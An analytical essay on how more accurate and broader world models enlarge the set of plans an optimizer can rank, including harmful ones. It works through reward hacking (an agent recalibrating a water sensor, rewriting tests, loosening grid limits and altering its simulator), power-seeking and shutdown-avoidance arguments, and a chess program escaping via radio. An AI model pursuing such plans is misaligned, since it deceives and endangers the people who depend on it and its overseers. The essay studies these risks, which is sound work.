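# How richer world models enlarge the set of plans an optimizer can find

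## World models, planners and objectives

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, compares it with two other ways to control a machine. A programmer can fix the machine's responses in advance, so that an office robot backs up whenever it gets too close to a wall, or the machine can learn its responses by trial and error or from examples. A planning system instead computes what to do from a description of the situation, the possible actions and the goal, so it can handle problems its programmers never considered. In planning competitions, for example, these systems face kinds of problems their programmers have not seen.

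The kind of optimizer discussed here has three parts. Its *world model* predicts the results of actions. Its *planner* generates possible plans and picks the one whose predicted result ranks highest according to its *objective*. The claim is that a more accurate and detailed world model lets a planner foresee the effects of more courses of action, including harmful ones the designers never thought of. On this view, only the objective determines which of them the planner prefers.

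### Prediction and preference

*K-PWM* (2026) illustrates world models with a child who expects a scolding after breaking a vase and a dog that expects food after standing on its hind legs. A machine's world model takes a description of the present situation and a proposed action, and predicts the next situation. Feeding that prediction back in with a second action gives a prediction for two steps ahead, and so on. A planner's *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead it considers.

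Researchers use the term "world model" for different things. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) separates a narrow sense, in which the model must predict what would happen if the agent took particular actions, from a broad sense that covers any model that predicts or generates future states of the world. A program that generates convincing video of a kitchen is a world model in the broad sense. Planning requires the narrow sense, because the video can look right and still show the wrong result when the robot pulls a different drawer. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes plausible predictions from "controllable" ones, which respond correctly to the robot's actions. It also defines a world model by its function rather than its architecture, which is sensible when systems differ so much. Under this definition, a world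 model is whatever in a system predicts the results of actions, whether that is a separate component or knowledge stored in the weights of a network that also does other things.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) stress in *stable-worldmodel* that a world model is not a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions as events unfold. The same model of a kitchen can be used to plan either laying the table or clearing it. The two jobs differ in their objective, which assigns a number to each predicted result, either a reward to maximize or a cost to minimize.

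Writing a good objective is difficult. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls it an engineering problem in its own right and mentions task success, execution time, energy use and safety as possible parts of a robot's reward. Designers usually end up with a *proxy objective*, which only approximates what they want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says proxies come from formulas that people write by hand or from scores that a system infers from human feedback, which can be noisy or inconsistent.

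In the simplest setting, a *plan* is a sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ. Each action aᵢ must be possible in state sᵢ and produces the next state sᵢ₊₁ = f(aᵢ, sᵢ), and the last state must satisfy the goal. When the effects of actions are uncertain, a fixed sequence is often not enough, and the plan has to be a policy. A plan becomes a *candidate plan* once the world model predicts its effects well enough for the planner to rank it. The planner effectively cannot choose a plan whose effects the model cannot predict, even if that plan would work.

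### One planning cycle

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a complete example on real robot arms. The arm's objective was to reproduce the scene in a photograph. A neural network called an encoder turned the current camera image and the photograph into grids of numbers. The planner then proposed 800 random movements, and the world model predicted the encoded scene that each would produce. The planner scored each movement a by the distance ‖P(a) − z‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted scene P(a) and the encoded photograph z. It kept the movements with the smallest distances, drew new ones resembling them, and went through ten such rounds. The arm carried out the movement the search had settled on, the camera took a new image, and the cycle began again. Each action took 16 seconds of computation.

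That planner looked only one step ahead, which is enough for reaching towards a point. Moving a cup to another place is harder because the hand must first go to the cup, so the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs. A longer horizon can make such help unnecessary, but errors accumulate as the model works from its own predictions, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences and ten billion ten-step ones.

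The common compromise is to predict several steps, carry out only the first or first few, and replan from what actually happened. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual scores on a simulated task, swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. It tentatively attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning. The check covered only that task, and the paper notes that models of other environments may be less accurate.

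The objective can also leave out most of what the model predicts. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), each plan had five actions, each carried out five times, and covered 25 steps of simulated time. The score used only the last predicted situation, so plans were ranked without regard to what happened before it.

### Where the plans come from

Searching every possible state works only for small problems. If 30 yes-or-no variables describe the situation, Geffner calculates, there are 1,073,741,824 possible states. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰, and a computer that generates ten million a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to generate them all. Planners therefore need a way to guide the search toward the goal. A blind search for a road route from Los Angeles to New York works outward from the start and finds the shortest way to Mexico City before it gets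 near New York. A rough estimate of the remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance to New York, lets the planner explore more promising routes first.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use, grows a tree whose nodes are situations and whose branches are actions. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) divides each round into four steps:

1. Selection: the program follows promising branches down to the edge of the tree.
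2. Expansion: it adds a new action there.
3. Simulation: it estimates the value of the resulting situation by acting on from it according to some default rule.
4. Backpropagation: it updates the running statistics of every node on the path back to the root.

A popular selection rule is to pick the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Q(s,a) is the estimated reward of action a in situation s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term is larger for actions the search has tried less often, and the constant C sets the weight of that term.

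Tree search suits board games, where the moves are countable. It may also be feasible for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, if a separate policy proposes the actions at each node. *WorldPlanner* (2025) runs tree search this way inside a learned visual world model, with a learned reward model as the objective. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, calls tree search infeasible for continuous actions.

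The crudest method for continuous actions is random shooting. The planner draws many action sequences at random, predicts the result of each and carries out the first action of the best sequence. The *cross-entropy method*, which the robot arm above used, repeats the draw and narrows the sampling range each time. In the point-cloud experiments, the planner drew 300 sequences per round from a bell curve, kept the 30 with the lowest cost, and reset the curve's centre and width to fit those 30.

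Gradient methods start from a single guess. The planner predicts its result, calculates how small changes to each action would affect the score, adjusts all the actions slightly to improve it, and repeats. This is fast. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a gradient planner that matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time, but only after they retrained the world model for gradient planning. Before the retraining, their planner tended to find action sequences that scored well in the model but failed in the simulator, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap on the maze task where they measured it. A planner's search method therefore affects which of the model's errors it encounters.

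A language model can also write out a plan in words. The same network may then both propose actions and predict their results, because text about the world describes both what people do and what happens next. Zhu describes systems that separate these two jobs again, using a language model as a simulator to predict the consequences of an action on a web page. Zhu also points to recent trials of general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude for controlling robots. It is disputed whether a language model that writes a plan has compared alternatives at all.

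### Accuracy, detail and scope

"A better world model" can mean several things, which differ in how they affect the set of candidate plans. One example is a planner that routes a delivery van.

*Accuracy* means fewer wrong predictions. Improving it can shorten the list of attractive plans as well as lengthen it. For example, correcting a map that shows a closed bridge as open removes a plan that would have failed, while correcting one that shows an open bridge as closed adds a plan that works.

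*Detail* means finer distinctions. A map without traffic data gives the same travel time for a route at seven in the morning and at nine. With hourly traffic figures, the planner can treat the two departure times as separate plans and prefer one of them.

*Scope* is how much of the world the model includes. A planner whose model covers customers and their telephones as well as roads can find plans that a model of roads alone can't represent, such as ringing a customer and asking them to meet the van on the main road.

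A world model can predict perfectly and still be useless for planning. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that turns every situation into the same constant. The model then always predicts the next encoded situation correctly, but all plans get the same score. Conversely, a compact model that keeps only what matters for control can support good decisions without reproducing its surroundings faithfully. Small errors in situations that the chosen actions lead to can do more damage than large errors elsewhere.

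The clearest recent measurements of real planners come from robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of the same encoder. They kept the planner's settings fixed for each robot, except for the horizon on harder tasks. In one simulated task, a kitchen appliance stood between the arm and its target. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Success at getting round it began to rise sharply at about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training and levelled off around 10²². In another task, the arm had to push an object and then return to its starting position, so only the object's position distinguished success from failure. No model trained with less than roughly 10²² operations succeeded. On a real arm, the largest model lifted an object in 50% of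 trials and the next largest in 30%.

This result depended on the kind of training as well as the amount. With the first training recipe, smaller models often beat larger ones at the obstacle. A clear trend appeared only after Zholus and colleagues finished the training on ten-step predictions instead of two-step ones, which fits the idea that the planner had lacked accuracy over a long horizon. The experiment is good evidence that a better model lets a planner find more workable plans, but these were all plans the researchers wanted, and the experiment did not look for harmful ones.

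### Model exploitation and reward hacking

One reason the highest-ranked plan can turn out badly is *model exploitation*, which means choosing a plan that scores well only because the world model is wrong. For example, the van's planner might choose a route over a bridge that closed last month because that route is still the shortest on its map. *RENEW* (2026) describes this problem in learned models, where optimisation finds transitions that the model misestimates and earns high scores that do not carry over to the real environment.

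Suppose the firm scores the planner by how many parcels the driver's scanner has registered as delivered by noon. A plan to scan every parcel at the depot at eight o'clock earns a perfect score, but no customer receives anything. Choosing a plan that satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose is called *reward hacking*. Every prediction behind this plan is correct, so a better map would not prevent it. The planner can find the plan only if its model includes the scanner.

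*Countdown-Code* (2026) builds a software version of the scanner problem. A language model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle, and a test file checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer is right. A model that rewrites the test so that it always passes gets the proxy reward without the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts the two failures into matching formulas. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. With the reward held fixed, a model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

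J_real(π) > J_real(π′), but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

One kind of reversal occurs when one policy does better in reality and another does better in the model. In reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022, the world stays fixed, but the true reward and the proxy rank the two policies in opposite orders. A model that matches reality exactly rules out the first kind of reversal but not the second, which does not depend on model error. Both definitions are broader than the everyday sense of the words, because they require only that such a pair of policies exist somewhere in the set under consideration, even if a planner never chooses the bad one.

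*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) draws the boundary less sharply, counting the exploitation of bugs in an environment as a form of reward hacking. Whether a simulator bug fits that description depends on what the simulator is for. If it stands in for a real building where a robot must walk, a gait that relies on faulty simulated physics is model exploitation, because the robot will fall over in the building. In a video game, the programmed world is the one that counts, so a player who skips half a level through a glitch really has finished faster. Here and in all the evidence that follows, the test that separates the two failures is whether the plan would still earn its score when carried out where the result matters.

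## The argument that better knowledge exposes more plans, good and bad

Suppose the only objective of a water plant's control agent is to minimize the number of alarms its water-quality sensor records over the coming week. The engineers have set the sensor to record one alarm for every hour of unsafe water. The agent's coarse world model predicts the effects of only three actions. It predicts ten alarms if the agent waits, four if the agent slows the pump, and two if the agent replaces the filter, so the agent replaces the filter.

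The engineers now want the agent to handle maintenance as well, and they train a finer model on the plant's service records. The new model makes the same predictions about the three old actions and covers two new ones. Cleaning the intake while fitting a new filter cuts the week's alarms to one. Raising the sensor's threshold cuts them to zero but leaves the water as unsafe as waiting would.

| Action | Recorded alarms | Hours of unsafe water | Models that predict its effects |
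|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | coarse and fine |
| Slow the pump | 4 | 4 | coarse and fine |
| Replace the filter | 2 | 2 | coarse and fine |
| Clean the intake, with a new filter | 1 | 1 | fine only |
| Recalibrate the sensor | 0 | 10 | fine only |

Every prediction in the table is correct. With the finer model, the planner finds a better honest plan and a harmful one, and it picks the harmful one because that plan's score of zero is lower than the honest plan's score of one. Unsafe water rises from two hours a week to ten. If the engineers score hours of unsafe water instead, the same planner with the same model cleans the intake, and unsafe water falls from two hours a week to one.

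The agent always had the controls to recalibrate the sensor. It never did so because the coarse model could not predict the result, so recalibration was not a candidate plan. The engineers could hardly have left that knowledge out of the finer model, since sensors drift and a maintenance agent has to know what recalibrating does.

New actions add more possible plans when plans are longer. Three actions allow 3³ = 27 three-step sequences, and five allow 5³ = 125. Of the 98 new sequences, 37 never touch the sensor and 61 include recalibrating it. If the week of counting starts after the last step, all 61 score a perfect zero. Scoring the water removes the incentive to recalibrate but doesn't penalize it. Cleaning the intake and then raising the sensor's threshold scores the same as cleaning the intake and then waiting, so a planner that breaks ties at random could still leave the plant without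 a working alarm.

More generally, write C for the set of plans that the coarse model can rank, C′ for the larger set that the finer model can rank, and S for the score that the planner maximizes. If both models predict correctly, then

max S over C′ ≥ max S over C,

because C′ contains every plan in C. More knowledge never lowers the best score the planner can reach. No such inequality holds for what the designers wanted, because the planner does not compute that.

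### The premises

The general argument has four premises:

1. Most real settings contain more workable strategies than people can survey, and some of those strategies are harmful.
2. A planner can choose only among plans whose effects its world model predicts, so a broader and more accurate model turns more of these strategies into candidate plans.
3. When a goal is hard enough, many of the plans that achieve it do harm along the way.
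4. Only the objective ranks the harmless plans above the harmful ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument about real-world settings in pages for Arbital, an online reference work. He calls a domain *rich* if its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through, and if its known rules don't let people prove that some outcome is impossible. Noughts and crosses on paper is not rich. The page *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that nearly every real-world problem is rich, or might be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many other things.

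The example is a game of chess against a person in a real room. A player could pick a move likely to fool this particular opponent. The player could also annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy or a promise to lose future games, drug them, shoot them, or switch the pieces while they look away. Bribing the referees might work, and so might tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In the most exotic plan, a chess computer uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent there.

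Each of these strategies requires different knowledge. Bribery requires a model of what the opponent wants, and the radio requires a model of the computer's own hardware. A program that models only the 64 squares can represent neither, however well it plays. The list is limited as evidence because a person wrote it. It shows that a real chess game has many more strategies than the rules suggest, but the argument also depends on strategies that people have not thought of.

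Yudkowsky calls that further step *cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is uncontainable in this sense if people cannot work out in advance all the strategies it might use. The familiar cause is superior skill. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of the space that they handle badly. Most anecdotes about programs with surprising solutions fit this description. A strange solution is a sign that the program searched where people had not looked, not necessarily that it is highly intelligent.

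In a stronger form of the argument, the agent knows facts that people lack. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution. The water plant's engineers are in a better position, because although they didn't think of recalibrating the sensor beforehand, any of them would see at once what it does.

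Not every causal connection gives an agent an option. A pebble thrown on Earth has some gravitational effect on the moon, but according to Arbital, even a very capable AI probably could not isolate an effect there that it could control. The claim about real domains is also probabilistic. Arbital proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports what follows from the standard axioms of set theory.

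### From possible strategies to candidate plans

A rich domain does not help a planner whose model leaves most of it out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) therefore makes the breadth of the model a condition of the argument. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that make and carry out plans using a world model and that also have "strategic awareness", meaning that the model is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and would use the answers in planning.

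AlphaGo fails this test of strategic awareness mostly because its model covers only the Go board. Even a perfect model of Go would not include an off switch. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, because they combine a route map with short-term predictions of traffic. A language model with all the relevant knowledge would also fail if it did not use that knowledge to choose what to do.

Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. The more options it has, the more likely one of them leads to an outcome it prefers. This is the same inequality as in the water plant example, but here the planner can act on it. A system whose model covers money, computers and people can predict that having more of them would let it reach a better score, so it can rank plans for acquiring them. Harmful plans don't have to involve gaining power, though. Carlsmith's example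 is a grid controller whose flawed objective leads it to send electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do serious damage without the controller gaining anything.

A planner may know enough to form a plan and still not consider it. Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes two ways a search can miss a plan to take over the world. Someone fetching coffee doesn't consider seizing power to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. A person without a conscience might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, although the robbery would pay. Better search would put the neighbour in danger, but the coffee drinker would still reject seizing power.

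### Danger in the plans

Rob Bensinger boldly states the premise about hard goals in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023). He argues that advanced AI is dangerous because of the sequences of actions that bring about hard-to-reach states of the world, not because of something murky about "agents" or self-awareness.

Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, with weights that depend on length. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. Bensinger holds that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. A project that difficult usually requires knowledge and technology that can be used for many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if the plan includes gathering resources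 and removing possible threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, applies the argument to curing cancer in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalized dialogue by Raymond Arnold (Raemon). He considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans fail. Of those that might work, most involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. Wentworth stresses that the harmful plans are on the list before anyone chooses or acts on one, so an "oracle" that only prints plans for people to read has the same problem as a robot that carries them out.

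Arnold considers having people inspect the plans and throw out the bad ones. For this to work, they would have to be able to tell which plans are bad and get through a great many before reaching a good one. A comment on the dialogue argues that a complete plan for biological research would be far too long to write down, because it would need a branch for every possible experimental result. A practical plan would instead tell people to run a reasoning system that processes the results as they come in. The inspectors would then have to judge that system without being able to read its later choices in the plan.

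Bensinger and Wentworth describe what most successful plans are like. But the water plant's planner ranked specific actions by a specific score and took the top one, which may not be typical of successful plans.

### What counting plans can show

Bensinger argues that current machine learning is on track to produce systems that resemble random draws from the space of plans *more* than they resemble a civilization of brilliant humans, though Bensinger does not think real systems draw plans at random. Training searches for whatever performs well, which need not include the complicated machinery in human brains that keeps human plans within familiar bounds. Bensinger does not think training on human text ensures humanlike plans either, because a system that imitated people well enough to invent brain emulation would more likely be an alien process that is good at imitation than a human with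 some noise added.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The planners that control robot arms begin with random movements, but they keep the best and draw new ones that resemble them. A language model starts much closer to human plans, since it learned from text in which people describe theirs. Such a system may still find plans no person would make, but the proportion of harmful plans among all those that could be written is poor evidence that it will. Carlsmith's essay credits Ben Garfinkel with a parody of this kind of inference: most ways of assembling car parts don't produce something that drives, so the car in front of you probably won't drive.

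Counts of plans also depend on how finely one describes the options. If the water plant's sensor has a hundred threshold settings that silence it and each counts as a separate action, plans that recalibrate the sensor far outnumber the others, even though the planner still faces the same choice between a false zero and a true one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a similar trick against a theorem by Turner and colleagues that counts possible reward functions. In their model, most reward functions favour staying switched on, because being switched off is a single state with no further options. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent does nothing there except something like counting sheep, so for everyone outside it is as good as switched off. By the same method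 of counting, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland.

The number of harmful plans affects how soon a search finds one. Suppose the water plant's planner draws ten of the 125 sequences at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the best. Since 61 of them recalibrate the sensor, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (64/125)¹⁰, or 99.9%. If only one of the 125 did so, the chance would be about 8% with ten draws, but more than 99.9% with a thousand. A planner that searches thoroughly will find even a rare harmful plan, and will choose it if the objective ranks it first.

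Counting plans can also give a rough measure of how much selection a safe plan needs. If only one working plan in a million is harmless, picking it out takes about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions would supply that much. Wentworth worries that the questions would have to capture human values, which are hard to specify. Counting plans does not show whether a given training process supplies the answers.

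### Difficulty and isolation from the world

Richard Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky prompted the dialogue, replied in the comments by applying the argument to other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, because chess programs already do this without seizing anything. Ngo thought it very likely fails for writing a Shakespeare-level poem, and guessed that it fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. He placed founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA and solving the alignment problem between these extremes. The argument has the same structure for every task, so its structure doesn't show where it starts to hold.

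One commenter replied that safety depends on both how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, whereas founding a large company is hard and involves many parts of the world. Another said that chess programs are safe because their programmers can describe the whole space in which the program operates and state exactly what winning means. A general system that knows about the outside world has vastly more plans available for the same game, and specifying which wins are acceptable is much harder.

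A third comment imagines an oracle that advises asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster takes the question as a threat to reveal an affair and loses on purpose. The oracle could find this plan only if its model included the grandmaster's private life. Ngo agreed that more agentic systems would complete such tasks better, but denied that a system has to be that agentic to play very well. Ngo was interested in the *first* system that can do a given task, which might be much better at science than at gaining power.

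The argument is stronger when considered by itself, because it then connects the danger of a task to what a world model must contain for the task to be possible. Nobody can build a product in a competitive industry without some model of customers and rivals. One commenter thought it would be easy to go from outwitting competitors to realizing that one could outwit people in general.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that the Lean community certified it the next day. The proof took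 months of work under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof supports Ngo's guess. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, yet a person and an AI system solved it by doing mathematics, so difficulty alone does not make a successful plan dangerous. But Claude learned from text about all kinds of subjects, whereas AlphaGo models only the game of Go. The isolation came from the task and the way people checked the result, not from limits on what Claude knew.

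That checking was unusually strict. According to Torres, it resolved four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted about a week earlier: whether the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the hypothesis mathematicians know, whether the code compiles, whether it ends in a proof of that theorem and not some other, and whether any step passes only because of a bug in the core program that checks Lean proofs. A careless check could have accepted a proof of the wrong statement or one that exploited such a bug, and neither would have settled the hypothesis. Mathematicians could name these loopholes in advance and close them, but people cannot do that in a rich domain. Nobody has a comparable list for founding a company, so the proof is little evidence about the entries in the middle of Ngo's list.

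*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who drew a more alarming lesson. He calls the result a "coal mine canary" and expects the methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. This forecast about capability is compatible with Ngo's guess about this particular task, since the same methods could later be applied to tasks that are not isolated.

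### Useful plans that an agent would not pursue

A planner that knows of a harmful but useful plan may still not want to carry it out. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals from the claim that many agents would therefore pursue it, which arguments about power-seeking often treat as one. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe requires the further claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

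The water plant's agent has an objective that covers only alarms, so it chooses whichever plan best serves that objective, regardless of other harms. Thorstad's objection applies to systems whose objectives include more of what people care about, and Thorstad argues that language models are closer to this. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what it would do while planning towards a goal, when nobody has asked about the harmful step.

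Thorstad also denies that a longer list of bad options makes a bad choice much more likely. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 is no more tempted to do harm when blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 become options. This is right if the objective scores every new option correctly, as hours of unsafe water did at the plant, but a proxy objective may score some incorrectly. Suppose a proxy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking any given harmful plan above the best honest one, and that these mistakes are independent. With ten harmful candidates, the chance that at least one ranks above the best honest plan is about 1%. With 5,000, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Real mistakes would cluster, since a proxy tends to misrank similar plans in the same way, so the true figure would rise more slowly. The number of candidates matters only because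 the objective is unreliable, as most objectives are.

Carlsmith's essay adds "inhibitions", which are aversions to particular steps, such as lying or killing, regardless of the consequences. At the water plant, the engineers might keep scoring the agent by alarms but forbid it to recalibrate. With the five actions in the table, the ban works and the planner cleans the intake. A finer model that included the plumbing might expose a plan to run a hose of clean water past the sensor, which breaks no rule and again scores zero. Yudkowsky and others expect a sufficiently capable system to find a way around almost any prohibition. Carlsmith replies that this assumes the system has many easy routes to its goal. If it has only a few, and each is risky or requires something it is averse to, it can still choose a harmless alternative that is good enough.

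## What theorems show when the model is right and the objective is wrong

A rational agent never has a reason to turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents that maximize expected utility, which is the average score of an action over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Suppose an agent scores its actions by u and can look at a signal y, such as a sensor reading, before it acts. Let a* be the action it would choose without looking. Once it has seen y, it picks the best action given y, which is at least as good as a*:

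max_a E[u(a) | y] ≥ E[u(a*) | y].

Averaging both sides over all the signals the agent might see gives

E_y[ max_a E[u(a) | y] ] ≥ E[u(a*)] = max_a E[u(a)].

The left side is what the agent can expect if it looks first, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. Looking cannot hurt on average, because the agent can always ignore the signal and do a*. Looking can still lead to a worse result in a particular case, and the averages match reality only if the agent's probabilities do.

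Now suppose the designer values something else, w. After each signal the agent takes the action that is best for u, but that action can be worse for w than a* was, so the first line of the proof does not hold for w.

For example, an agent prepares a firm's tax returns and is scored on the money it saves. The tax office audits half of all returns. An honest return saves 100, while a false one saves 300 if it isn't audited and costs 500 if it is. If the agent doesn't know which returns will be audited, a false return is worth −100 on average, so it files honestly. If it learns in advance which ones will be audited, it files honestly for those and falsely for the rest. Its average score doubles to 200, while the share of honest returns falls from 100% to 50%. Knowing about the audits made an action the agent already had worth choosing, whereas better knowledge at the water plant added new actions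 to the list.

Information can also help both the agent and the owners, as when the agent learns which of two lawful allowances is larger, but Good's theorem guarantees a gain only for the agent.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) express in bits of information how good an objective must be for a fully informed agent to pursue it safely. Their agent knows the true probability of every outcome under every policy, so no harm in their model comes from false predictions. The designer's true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the agent maximizes a proxy r̂.

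Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first follows an *uninformed policy*, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second knows its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary objective, such as a high output from an untrained network that takes its camera images as input. A superintelligent robot with that objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The *safety threshold* V† lies somewhere between the two agents' average true rewards, and they call anything below it catastrophic.

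The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. Write p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Write b for the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. Under assumptions discussed below, an agent that reaches the safety threshold must have a proxy that satisfies

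I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ b).

I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. D measures how far apart two probabilities are: D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

For a threshold of 0.5, a baseline b of 0.01 and an attainability of 0.001, D = 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99), which is about 2.33 bits. Dividing D by the attainability gives roughly 2,330 bits.

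A simple case shows where the multiplication comes from. All outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which group it will be. For the agent's choice to have about a 50% chance of being safe, the top outcome must therefore be safe in about half of the groups. If only 1% of outcomes are safe, raising the chance for one group from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so all 1,000 groups together take at least about 2,330 bits.

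The minimum of 2,330 bits is small enough to fit into 300 characters of plain text. If the designer conveys the true reward by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2,330 choices, and possibly more, because the theorem gives only a minimum. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. They consider an agent that maintains software for a company, where an outcome is the entire record of future requests, data and logs. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the minimum would rise from 2,330 bits to 2.33 billion.

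The paper's example of a catastrophe involves a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could patch either loophole after noticing it, but the theorem concerns how hard it is to rule out all such loopholes in advance.

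### What the bound depends on

The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that arbitrary objectives lead to disaster, and the number b expresses this assumption. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.01, the same formula would require only about 29 bits. The argument for a very low b is informal and close to Bensinger's argument about plans drawn at random, and it has the same weakness when used to describe trained systems.

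A more doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible can infer nothing about the others. But human preferences about similar outcomes are related. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known classes. Outcomes in a class have the same reward, and different classes are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of a class. They argue that this need not help much, because if the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all out of reach, the class is no more attainable than a single member.

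But that is an extreme case. Suppose instead that a class contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being able to reach at least one of them, and the minimum falls from 2,330 bits to 3.7. So the size of the bound depends almost entirely on how human preferences generalize and on whether similar outcomes become unattainable together. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem shows that a short objective *can* be hopeless for a knowledgeable agent, but it doesn't yet give a usable estimate for any real one.

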